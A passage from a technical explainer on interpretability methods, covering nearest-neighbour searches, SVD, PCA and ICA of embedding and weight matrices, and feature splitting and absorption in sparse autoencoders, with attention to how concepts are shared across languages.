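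If each vector is a concept part plus a language part, then whether *chien* is among the nearest neighbours of "dog" depends on how large the two parts are. In the invented example, "dog" and *chien* are 8 units apart, entirely along the language direction. "Dog" and "cat" differ only in the concept part, so the distance between them is the distance between $v_{\text{DOG}}$ and $v_{\text{CAT}}$. If that distance is 5 units, the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat", and many English animal names may come before the first French word. If it is 12 units, *chien* is nearer than "cat", although the vectors are still made of a concept part and a language part.

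Whether translations get similar vectors seems to depend on the model. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) examined the input embeddings of two families of multilingual models. Zimmerman and colleagues cite its conclusion that similarities between these vectors are highly interpretable but that the geometry differs between the families. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, a flat boundary could separate tokens of different writing systems with an average accuracy of 99.2%. In mT5, a Google model, the 50 nearest neighbours of a token came from 7.61 writing systems on average and were often translations.

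How each model uses its embedding table may explain part of the contrast. XLM-RoBERTa uses one table both to read tokens and to score them as output, and output vectors need a large language component to keep words from the wrong language improbable. mT5 has a separate table for output, so its input vectors can encode little about language. But the two families also differ in training data, vocabulary and objective, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

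A list of nearest neighbours can therefore miss translation relationships that the vectors contain. Subtracting each language's average vector from its token vectors before the search removes most of any fixed component shared by that language's tokens. In the invented example, this gives "dog" and *chien* the same vector, while "cat" stays as far from "dog" as before. In the separate arrangement, the same subtraction would leave "dog" and *chien* as unrelated as before.

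## Singular vectors, principal components and independent components

Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, matrix factorisation doesn't need a starting word. It takes a whole table of vectors and returns a set of directions, and a researcher then looks at which tokens lie furthest along each one. The groups depend heavily on how the method chooses its directions, so two methods can return quite different groups from the same vectors.

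### From a weight matrix to lists of words

The simplest case is the output matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Row $t$ is the unembedding vector $u_t$. As a sum of pieces, its singular value decomposition is

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,p_i\,q_i^{\top}$$

Here $p_i$ is a column of $U$ and contains one number for every token. Its partner $q_i$, a column of $V$, is a direction in the space of the model's final states. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the piece. If $h$ is the final state after layer normalisation, the scores of all the tokens are

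$$Wh=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(q_i\cdot h)\,p_i$$

A state that reaches far along $q_i$ therefore raises the scores of tokens with large positive entries in $p_i$ and lowers the scores of those with large negative entries. The recipe follows directly:

1. Factorise the matrix.
2. Take one column $p_i$ and sort the vocabulary by its entries.
3. Read the tokens at the top of the list, and preferably also those at the bottom.

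The entry for token $t$ equals $u_t\cdot q_i/\sigma_i$, so apart from normalisation this is the VocabProj method applied to the direction $q_i$.

Matrices inside the model need one more step, because their rows don't correspond to tokens. An attention or MLP matrix reads from the residual stream or writes to it (the MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). The singular vectors on the residual-stream side have as many entries as an unembedding vector, so multiplying them by the output matrix gives a score for every token.

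The factorisation is older than neural language models. Latent semantic analysis, a document-search technique from around 1990, counts how often each word occurs in each document, reduces the weight of very common words and decomposes the resulting table. Its directions also often correspond to recognisable topics. So a readable list of words for a direction is weak evidence that a network has computed anything beyond word statistics.

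The projection onto the vocabulary came later. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended it to all the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They worked mostly with GPT-2. To convert a weight vector into token scores and back, they used the transpose of the embedding matrix. An exact inverse is the mathematically natural choice, but people read only the few highest-scoring tokens, and with the exact inverse those tokens represent the vector poorly.

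Token scores can also be used to compare models. Two networks trained from different random starting points have unrelated coordinates, but if they use the same vocabulary, the scores have the same meaning in both. When Dar and colleagues converted the weights of two such BERT models into token scores, each layer of one matched the layer at the same depth in the other.

By the end of 2022, interpretability researchers had combined this projection with singular value decomposition. Many of the leading directions in GPT-2's later layers gave readable lists of tokens. The first direction of a matrix often mainly separated common tokens from rare ones.

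### Three output matrices

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the recipe to the output matrices of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper introduces a Vocabulary Cluster Score (VCS) for each singular vector. It is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding vectors of the top $k$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_k$:

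$$\mathrm{VCS}(i)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{u_{t_a}\cdot u_{t_b}}{\lVert u_{t_a}\rVert\,\lVert u_{t_b}\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if all the top tokens' vectors point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives results for the 30 strongest singular vectors of each model, with $k=20$. The ratio compares the strongest singular value with the next one.

| Model | Tokens | Dimensions | Ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ | Mean VCS | Highest VCS | Top tokens of the highest-scoring vector |
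|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 1.90 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Punctuation and words such as "and", "the" |
| Gemma 2 2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 3.82 | 0.39 | 0.88 | English words in historical spelling |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 1,536 | 5.92 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Hangul, the Korean script |

The paper's figures are not fully consistent. Its appendix gives 0.41 for the GPT-OSS vector, and its text gives 0.66 for two other Qwen vectors, also Hangul. The tightest clusters contain the same kinds of token whichever figures are used.

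None of these clusters is based on meaning. The Gemma list includes "itſelf", "houſe", "Monſieur" and "Jeſus", which share only the long s (ſ), a letter that printers used before the nineteenth century. The Korean tokens in Qwen share a script, and Miyashita judged their semantic coherence to be low.

Many of the looser GPT-OSS lists also seem to depend on spelling. In one, every token is in capitals with a leading space. Miyashita describes it as formal specification vocabulary because it contains "VALID", "REQUIRED" and "OPTION", but it also contains "SOME" and "SINGLE". Another list consists of Spanish words preceded by a full stop, as in program code (".usuario", ".estado", ".codigo"). The words in a third, such as "pizzas", "tacos", "laptops" and "casinos", share a plural ending rather than a meaning.

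The clearest group by meaning, found in Gemma, contains "obviously", "needlessly", "inevitably" and "Ironically", along with the French *malheureusement* ("unfortunately"). Its VCS is 0.28, well below Gemma's average of 0.39. Miyashita acknowledges that the score can't distinguish similar meaning from similar script or function, and that someone has to read the tokens to tell which it is. None of the forty lists the paper prints for GPT-OSS and Gemma is a set of translations of one word.

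Output vectors need a large language component, so a method that extracts the largest differences will identify script and language before concepts.

Miyashita takes the historical spellings as evidence that Gemma's training data contained a great deal of digitised old text, but they could also mean that it contained very little. Tokens that are almost never the correct next token in training all receive similar small updates that lower their probability and hardly any that raise it, so they can end up with similar vectors. Every token also has exactly one row in the factorised matrix, however often it occurs in text. A large family of rare tokens can therefore produce a singular vector with a large singular value that the model hardly uses.

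The strongest singular vector could have almost no effect on the model's output, because it may point along a part $m$ that every unembedding vector shares. The product $m\cdot h$ adds the same amount to every token's score, and this amount cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. Principal component analysis (PCA) removes the shared part by subtracting the average row from every row before the factorisation. Its directions, the principal components, are those along which the rows vary most.

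### Why one direction can hold several meanings

Both methods also return only perpendicular directions, and subtracting the average doesn't change that. Suppose 100 animal words have vectors of length 1 in one direction, and 100 food words have vectors of length 1 in another, 60 degrees away. The strongest singular vector lies halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, because that direction captures the most squared length, three quarters of the total. The next must be perpendicular to it and captures the remaining quarter.

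Every animal word and every food word has the same coordinate on the stronger direction, about 0.87, so its token list mixes the two groups. On the weaker direction, animals are at +0.5 and foods at −0.5, so its list has animals at the top and foods at the bottom. Neither direction represents animals alone or foods alone. If there were 200 animal words, the stronger direction would tilt towards the animals, even though no word's vector had changed.

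The weaker direction also shows why the bottom of a list matters. Reversing the signs of both $p_i$ and $q_i$ leaves their product unchanged, so which end of a singular vector counts as positive is arbitrary. The two ends can hold groups that are not opposites in any ordinary sense. An entry in an SAE dictionary has only one end, because its activation can't be negative.

Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, found axes like this in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model lists of four words from one category, such as sports, and measured how the state at the last word differed from when that word stood alone. They then fitted a linear map that predicts this difference from the average embedding of the four words, and factorised the map. For layer 23, one of the leading directions has "lemon", "chicken" and "olive" at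 one end and "anchor", "drill" and "shovel" at the other. Another has "fir", "ant" and "moth" opposite "biology", "allergy" and "garlic". The researchers called the second strongest direction uninterpretable. It has "paintings", "land" and "movies" opposite "senior", "forward" and the Afrikaans *hierdie* ("this").

One axis can separate food from tools because few of the categories would contain both, even though the two are not opposites. The researchers fitted this matrix to summarise the model's behaviour on this task, and it is not one of the model's own weight matrices. They fitted it on lists of category members, so it is unsurprising that categories appear in it.

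The map captures something general about the task. On new lists, its predictions were more than 80% as good as they could be, given the variation caused by word order. The map's link to the output is weaker. Lepori and colleagues predicted which tokens a list makes more probable, first from the plain embeddings and then from the embeddings stretched along the map's axes. Stretching improved the predictions in three of five models, made no difference in one and worsened them in another.

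### Nearly equal singular values

Even if meanings were perpendicular, the factorisation might not find them. Suppose two pieces have the same singular value $\sigma$. Rotate each pair of vectors by any angle $\theta$:

$$p_1'=\cos\theta\,p_1+\sin\theta\,p_2,\qquad p_2'=-\sin\theta\,p_1+\cos\theta\,p_2$$

and do the same to $q_1$ and $q_2$. When the products are multiplied out, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

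$$\sigma\,(p_1'q_1'^{\top}+p_2'q_2'^{\top})=\sigma\,(p_1q_1^{\top}+p_2q_2^{\top})$$

The rotated vectors give an equally valid decomposition of the same matrix. The matrix determines the plane the two vectors span, but not their directions within it. If $p_1$ listed animals and $p_2$ listed tools, $p_1'$ could list both.

Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. If the singular values are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a small disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ links the two pieces, the vectors rotate by an angle $\theta$ with

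$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}$$

In GPT-OSS-120B, the singular vector for the list of Spanish code words has a value of 5.42, and the next vector, whose list mixes English plurals with fragments of German, has a value of 5.40. A disturbance of 0.01, less than 0.2% of either value, would rotate these two vectors by 22.5 degrees. It would rotate the two strongest vectors by less than 0.1 degrees, because their values, 21.76 and 11.44, are much further apart.

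In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top tokens of several singular vectors are all punctuation and brackets. In the instruction-tuned version, the top tokens of the vectors with the same rank are Turkish, Korean and English words, and Miyashita concludes that fine-tuning reassigned the vectors. But the singular values fall only from 22.88 to 14.31 between the second and the twentieth. When values are this close, a small change in the weights can rotate or reorder the vectors even if the space they span together barely changes, which could explain the different tokens. Comparing the spaces spanned by these vectors would be a better test than comparing the vectors rank by rank.

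*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, nevertheless treats the pieces of GPT-2's MLP matrices as natural units. Each "detector-effector unit" pairs a singular vector that detects a pattern in the input with one that encodes the output. The paper also measures each unit's direct contribution to the model's predictions, which a token list can't reveal. It argues that sparse autoencoders take far more computing power and only approximate the model, whereas singular vectors come straight from the weights.

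The pieces do add up to the weights exactly, but so do countless other sets. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$U\Sigma V^{\top}=(U\Sigma R)(R^{-1}V^{\top})$$

and the columns and rows on the right are another exact decomposition. What singles out the singular vectors is that they are perpendicular and come in order of strength. Measuring a unit's effect on predictions can show that the model uses it, but the unit may still contain several meanings.

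### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses a different rule to choose its directions. The usual procedure begins with PCA and then rescales the principal components so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Let $Z$ be the whitened table, with a row for each word. ICA multiplies it by a rotation:

$$S=ZR_{\text{ICA}}$$

After whitening, variance is the same along every axis, so ICA chooses the rotation using the shape of the distribution along each axis. By the central limit theorem, a mixture of many independent quantities tends towards the bell curve of a normal (Gaussian) distribution. An axis that mixes several meanings should therefore look more Gaussian than an axis with only one. On a pure "cars" axis, most words would be near zero and a few would have very large values.

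The algorithm rotates the axes to make each one as non-Gaussian as it can. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, used the measure

$$\bigl(\mathbb E[\log\cosh s]-\mathbb E[\log\cosh g]\bigr)^2$$

where $s$ is a word's coordinate on the axis and $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable. If the word vectors were themselves Gaussian, every rotation would score the same and the method would fail.

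Whitening also handles the 60-degree angle between the animal and food directions in the example. In a large vocabulary where most words belong to neither group, a word's amount of "animal" is nearly uncorrelated with its amount of "food", so whitening widens the angle between the two directions to roughly 90 degrees. A rotation can then align one axis with each direction. When mapped back to the original space, the axes are again 60 degrees apart, which is impossible for singular vectors because they are always perpendicular.

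Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional word2vec vectors on an English corpus of 17 million words. The ICA axes included separate ones for dishes, cars, films, Italian things and Japanese things. "Ferrari" scores high on the car and Italian axes, "Fellini" on film and Italian, and "sushi" on dish and Japanese. To test how coherent the axes were, the researchers mixed an unrelated word with the top five words of each axis and measured how clearly it stood out. The average score was 1.57 for ICA and 1.13 for PCA.

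The two sets of axes differ only by a rotation, which leaves all the similarities between words unchanged. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) illustrates this with "ultraviolet" and "light" in GloVe, another set of English word vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.485 under either method. With ICA, both words score high on an axis for the light spectrum, which alone contributes 0.296 of that similarity. With PCA, many axes contribute a little each, so a researcher can't identify the relation from any single component.

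The 2024 paper also applied ICA separately to GloVe and to states from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160m. After matching axes by correlation, the researchers found over 100 with a common meaning across all five, but none with PCA. Models can therefore have common structure even when PCA finds no common axes.

### Matching axes in separately trained languages

The result most relevant to translations comes from fastText, a successor to word2vec with published vectors for 157 languages. Each language's vectors were trained separately on its own corpus, so no two languages share any weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues took 50,000 words from each of seven languages (English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese) and ran ICA on each language alone, which gave 300 axes per language.

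They used a dictionary only at this point, and it supplied 11,965 translation pairs for English and Spanish. For each of the 300 × 300 combinations of an English axis and a Spanish axis, they computed the correlation between the coordinates of the English words and those of their translations. They paired off the two axes with the highest correlation, then the next highest, and so on. They did the same for the other five languages.

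Among the 100 best-matched axes, matched English and Spanish axes had clearly positive correlations, while most unmatched pairs had correlations close to zero. The five best-matched axes concerned first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Picking the best of 90,000 correlations will always produce some matches, but when the researchers matched principal components in the same way, the matches were much weaker.

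To test the match by translation, the researchers lined up the axes and checked whether the nearest word to an English word was its translation, averaging over Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. ICA was right 19.48% of the time and PCA 0.92%. A linear map fitted to translation pairs reached 84.72%, so the geometries of the languages correspond much more closely than the matched axes alone show. The paper's description of ICA as comparable to such supervised methods holds only after each language's vectors are randomly distorted, and only against a supervised map restricted to rotations. The distortion cut that map's accuracy from 84.95% to 18.72%, while ICA still scored 18.60% because whitening removes distortions of that kind.

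ICA starts from random values, so some axes might appear in a single run only by chance. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, checked this on the fastText vectors for English, Japanese and Chinese. For each language, they ran ICA ten times and sorted the resulting 3,000 axes into 300 clusters. They counted a cluster as reproducible if its axes were much more similar to one another than to the other axes (a quality index above 0.8). English had 118 such clusters, Chinese 104 and Japanese 64, so more than half the axes from a single run may be unreliable.

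Li and colleagues then took the 118 most stable axes from each language, which for Japanese and Chinese included some below the threshold. They tested whether axes from different languages were statistically independent over translated words, with error rates set at 1%. The tests linked 120 of the 354 axes into 47 groups, 26 of which included all three languages. About a third of the axes therefore have a counterpart in at least one other language, which is far from a universal set but hard to explain by chance.

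In their examples, the axes match in topic across languages, although few of the top words are translations of each other. One group has "boat", "sail" and "buoy" at the top in English, the words for "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling" in Japanese, and those for "fisherman", "sampan" and "whaling" in Chinese. Another has "war", "army" and "navy" in English and the words for "trench", "division" and "infantry" in Japanese.

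Five people fluent in all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough. They agreed with one another 70% of the time, against 53% expected by chance, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364. The paper interprets this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement, but kappa measures only how much the judges agreed with each other, and they could have agreed that a match was poor.

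Coarse topics are partly to be expected from ICA, because it can't return more axes than the vectors have dimensions. Here that means 300 axes for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. One of them can represent seafaring, but there are too few to give every word like "bridge" a separate axis.

Separate models trained on different languages can therefore have similar axes. People write about ships, meals and armies in every language, and the words for each topic appear in similar contexts across languages. If a researcher finds an army component for English text in a multilingual model and another for Japanese text, the two may correspond only because both languages have military vocabulary. The fastText experiments needed a dictionary to match axes across languages. Showing that the model itself connects the languages would take stronger evidence, such as a single component that is active on the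 same content in both, with no dictionary needed to match it.

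## When a sparse autoencoder shares one feature among related words

A sparse autoencoder can learn one feature for a word and its translations, because it uses a single dictionary to reconstruct the model's activations for text in every language. Training minimizes a loss, and whether one feature for both "dog" and *chien* gives a lower loss than two depends on the size of the dictionary, the strength of the sparsity penalty and how often each word occurs.

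### A worked example of the cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's state at a word is

$$x=c+0.5\,u$$

Here $c$ is a direction for the word's concept and $u$ is a direction for its language. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. "Dog" and *chien* have the same $c$ but different $u$. The same sum can describe "dog" and "dogs" if $u$ is a direction for the word form instead.

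In this example, the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the activations, and every feature's direction has length 1. In practice, penalizing activations pushes them slightly below their best-fitting values, which researchers call shrinkage. The example ignores shrinkage, which would lower the losses given below by at most 0.005 and leave their order unchanged.

A feature along $c$ can represent the concept in every language. It activates at 1 but leaves out $0.5u$, giving a squared error of 0.25. A separate feature for each word, pointing along $x$, reconstructs the state exactly with an activation of $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.118$. The SAE can also reconstruct it exactly with two features, a concept feature at 1 and a language feature at 0.5.

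| Dictionary | Error | Penalty | Loss per word | Features needed for 1,000 concepts in 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature per concept | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 1,000 |
| One feature per word | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 20,000 |
| Concept features plus language features | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 1,020 |

Separate word features have the lowest loss because the penalty is proportional to the distance travelled along the features' directions to reach $x$. The straight line is shorter than going along $c$ and then along $u$, however large or small the language part is. An SAE that keeps the $K$ largest activations has a similar incentive, because a word feature takes up one of the $K$ places and the combination takes up two. Sparsity therefore favours splitting when enough features are available.

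With only 1,020 features, however, the SAE does better by sharing features among related words. One feature per word would cover only about 5% of the 20,000 words. If the SAE instead used 1,000 features for the English words, and each also activated on the word's translations, the "dog" feature would have an activation of about 0.89 on *chien* and leave an error of 0.45. With all 20 languages equally common, the average loss would be about 0.52, compared with 0.15 for concept and language features.

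The model's own contribution to the result is the size of the language part. Replace 0.5 by a number $a$. Compared with a single shared feature, separate word features then save

$$a^2-0.1\left(\sqrt{1+a^2}-1\right)\approx0.95\,a^2$$

each time a word occurs. That is 0.24 for $a=0.5$ but less than 0.01 for $a=0.1$. If the model represents "dog" and "Dog" almost identically, splitting them hardly lowers the loss, and they are likely to share a feature even in a large dictionary. Translations with a large language part will split sooner.

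### Why the rarer language drops out first

Training minimises an average over text, so common words count for more. Suppose a concept gets a single feature, and 90% of its occurrences are in English and 10% in French. Setting the feature's direction at the average state gives

$$d=c+0.45\,u_{\text{en}}+0.05\,u_{\text{fr}}$$

which is close to the best direction for one feature. Leave $d$ at this length. The best-fitting activation for a state $x$ is then $x\cdot d/(d\cdot d)$:

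$$\text{English: }\frac{1.225}{1.205}\approx1.02\qquad\qquad\text{French: }\frac{1.025}{1.205}\approx0.85$$

The remaining error is about 0.005 in English and 0.38 in French. The French error is larger than the 0.25 that $c$ alone would leave, because the feature adds an English component to a French word.

JumpReLU SAEs set any activation below a learned threshold to zero. A threshold of 0.95 would keep this feature active in English and turn it off in French, but no threshold could keep it active only in French. If the two languages were equally common, the activation would be 1 in both, so no threshold could separate the languages.

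The encoder has its own vector, which could instead respond to $c$ alone and give the same activation in both languages. But the example shows the direction of frequency's effect and implies more misses in rarer languages, which researchers can measure.

How often a word occurs also affects whether it gets its own feature. If a dictionary already has its 1,020 concept and language features, adding one for a single word lowers the loss from 0.150 to 0.112 whenever that word occurs. This reduction adds up fastest for the most common words, which in most training corpora are English. So as a dictionary grows, common English words should get their own features first, while rarer translations continue to share features.

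### What larger dictionaries contain

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet differed in size but were trained on the same model. In the clearest example of feature splitting, the smallest dictionary had one "San Francisco" feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Excluding dead features, the dictionaries had roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million features, so the number of San Francisco features grew about as fast as the number of live features. This is one topic in one model, and other topics may split at different rates.

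The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary, yet it covers at least six languages besides English. Under the frequency rule Templeton and colleagues found, a concept needs to occur about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of its own feature in that dictionary. English mentions of the bridge could pass that threshold, but Vietnamese or Greek mentions are presumably much rarer. A dictionary can therefore have separate features for San Francisco's sights but be too small to split one of them by language.

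A concept can be present in the rebuilt activations even if it has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, in the concept-plus-language option, a feature for the concept and a feature for the language together specify the word.

Some of the extra features are new rather than splits of old ones. For example, the middle and largest dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to distinguish new features from finer versions of old ones. They took eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they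 call stitching.

If a moved feature lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE now represents the same information twice, and the feature should replace an existing one. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted features by their decoder directions. For GPT-2, they classed a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. They added the novel features and then swapped the overlapping groups, going from 768 features to 12,288 in four steps. The error fell on average at each step.

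In the worked example, the direction for a French word has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the direction for its concept, so stitching would class the word's feature as a finer version of the concept feature. The paper found some features that resembled several features in the smaller SAE and looked like combinations of them, which simple splitting wouldn't produce.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why a sparse autoencoder may learn features for combinations. It can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for each object. With nine features, one for each pairing, only one has to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" feature even if colour and shape are independent. A grid of concepts and languages has the same structure, with "French dog" in place of "blue square".

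To take such combinations apart, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features of smaller SAEs. In the worked example, the directions for two translations have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while those for two words that share only a language have 0.2. A second SAE could in principle recover the concepts and languages from 20,000 separate word features. Different features for "dog" and *chien* in a large dictionary don't by themselves show that the model represents the two words separately.

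The paper calls units of analysis canonical if they are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. The novel features show that smaller SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE shows that the features of larger ones can be divided. The random seed also affects which features an SAE finds, which counts against uniqueness. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for a given task. So a count of features shared across languages depends on the particular dictionary as well as the model.

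### When a specific feature takes over from a general one

Suppose English "dog" gets its own feature in a dictionary that also has a feature for "dog" in every language. The general feature is then unnecessary on the English word, because the English feature's direction already includes $c$, and activating both would only add to the penalty. An encoder vector of $c-2u_{\text{en}}$ can turn the general feature off for the English word, since it gives 1 on *chien* and 0 on "dog". The general feature would then cover "dog" in 19 languages but not in English.

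In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this effect feature absorption and reproduced it in a toy model. They placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, one SAE entry was active on the first feature only if the second was absent, and another entry pointed in the direction of their sum.

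Absorption happened with exactly as many dictionary entries as features, so it doesn't require extra entries. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 per unit of activation, activating two features of strength 1 adds 0.2 to the loss, while activating one feature along their sum adds 0.141. Both reconstruct the state perfectly.

To test real models, the team used a task with clear answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked about a new word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, on the activations at that word. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe for each letter.

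One feature in layer 3 seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often the feature is right when active with the share of S words it catches, is 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Instead, a feature for variants of "short", including "short" itself and "SHORT", is active. This feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for the "starts with S" feature, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

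Setting the "short" feature to zero affected the model's choice of letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that lies along the probe, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the direction for this group of word forms also encodes their first letter. A label such as "the word short" describes when the feature is active but leaves out the information about the first letter that the feature adds to the state.

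Chanin and colleagues measure absorption for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main feature for the letter. Add another feature only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, which indicates ordinary splitting, such as one feature for "l" and another for "L".
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features is active.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active feature would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the average of the others.
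4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It rose as dictionaries became wider and as fewer features were active per token. The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and smaller sets of their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. There was no obvious pattern by layer.

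These rates are probably too low, because the metric excludes cases in which several features take over together or the main feature is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to another token position and ablating features at the word itself has little effect.

### Overlapping groups

The toy model assumes a strict hierarchy, in which every case of the specific feature is also a case of the general one. Word groups that include translations don't fit this assumption well. A feature for "home" and its translations can't be a special case of "starts with H" if it covers the German *zuhause*, which starts with Z.

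Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe both splitting and absorption by treating concepts and features as sets of inputs. Let $\theta$ be the set on which a broad feature is active and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$ the sets for narrower features. Splitting means that

$$\theta\approx\theta_1\cup\dots\cup\theta_r$$

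with little overlap between the narrower sets. Absorption means that a feature for a general concept is inactive on part of a more specific one.

They also prove when one ReLU feature can match a concept exactly. The feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so an exact match is possible only if the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples does not touch the corresponding region for all other examples. In the worked example, the boundary $x\cdot c=0.5$ separates "dog" in all 20 languages from every other word. One feature could therefore cover "dog" in every language, and if a trained feature misses some of them, the cause is training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a feature that an encoder could represent.

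The researchers applied this framework to 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 tokens from the first-letter task. They found 7,067 features that had absorbed a letter. Each was active on some tokens where the letter's main feature was not, and about half of the tokens they were active on didn't begin with the letter. Most of these features represented words or word stems, often with translations. One covered "home", *hogar*, *hjem* and *zuhause*, and another covered "love", *Liebe*, *aime* and *amor*.

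Groups of translations can cause absorption. The word feature and the letter feature both apply to "home", and the SAE uses the more specific one, the word feature. If that feature's direction includes "starts with H", it should also add a little of that to *zuhause*, which doesn't start with H. Training can still favor this if the error on some members of a group is smaller than the saving from using fewer features on the others.

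No single feature accounts for most of the tokens that a letter's main feature misses. In the TopK SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features and at most 80 active, each absorbing feature accounted for about 1% of these tokens, and together they accounted for 50–71%. Some misses come from Gemma rather than the SAE, because Gemma only weakly encodes the first letter of certain Indonesian verbs.

When SAEs were allowed more active features, general features missed fewer related words. In the sparsest SAEs, a general feature was active on 41% of the tokens that activated a related specific feature. This rose to 91% and then 99% as the number of active features increased. At the highest level, however, features became so broad that they also covered unrelated concepts.

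In TopK SAEs, many of the gaps arise in the final selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring features. With 20 features active per token, the general feature's score before selection was positive on 85–96% of the tokens where the specific feature was active but the general one was not. A random feature's score was positive on 2–12%. The encoder had responded to the general concept, but 20 other features had higher scores. Researchers who suspect a gap in a shared feature can check these earlier scores to see whether the feature failed to respond to the word or was removed in the selection.

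### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Several later designs try to keep general features active. The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains dictionaries of several sizes at once, each containing the smaller ones. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activations using only its own features, so the smallest has to do so without the features that the larger ones add.

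Suppose that in the worked example the smallest dictionary contains the 1,020 concept and language features, and only a larger one contains the feature for English "dog". Turning off the concept and language features on "dog" would still lower the penalty by 0.038. But the smallest dictionary would then reconstruct nothing at that word, adding an error of 1.25, so absorption across the two levels would no longer reduce the total loss.

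A Matryoshka SAE is more likely to learn broad features because its small inner dictionary has too few entries to give each word its own. When it shares a feature across languages, that is therefore partly a product of the design. Absorption can still occur between features that enter at the same level. Other recent designs arrange features in trees, which may not suit translations, since a feature for the French word "chien" belongs under both "dog" and "French".

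### Training an SAE on English alone

The SAE's training text could also affect sharing. Researchers trained many public SAEs mainly on English, even for models that can use dozens of languages. In the worked example, an SAE trained only on English would give "dog" a feature along $c+0.5u_{\text{en}}$. That feature would also respond to *chien*, with an activation of 0.89, even though the training text contained no French. The rebuilt state would contain an English component instead of the French one and slightly too little of $c$. The squared error would be 0.45, which is 36% of the squared length of the state.

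Features can be multilingual even when the SAE wasn't trained on multiple languages, just as features learned from text in Claude 3 Sonnet also respond to images. If a feature from an English-only SAE is active on translations, the connection must come largely from the model, although English text does contain some foreign words and names. An SAE trained on many languages could also learn the connection from its own data, but it should represent language-specific components better.

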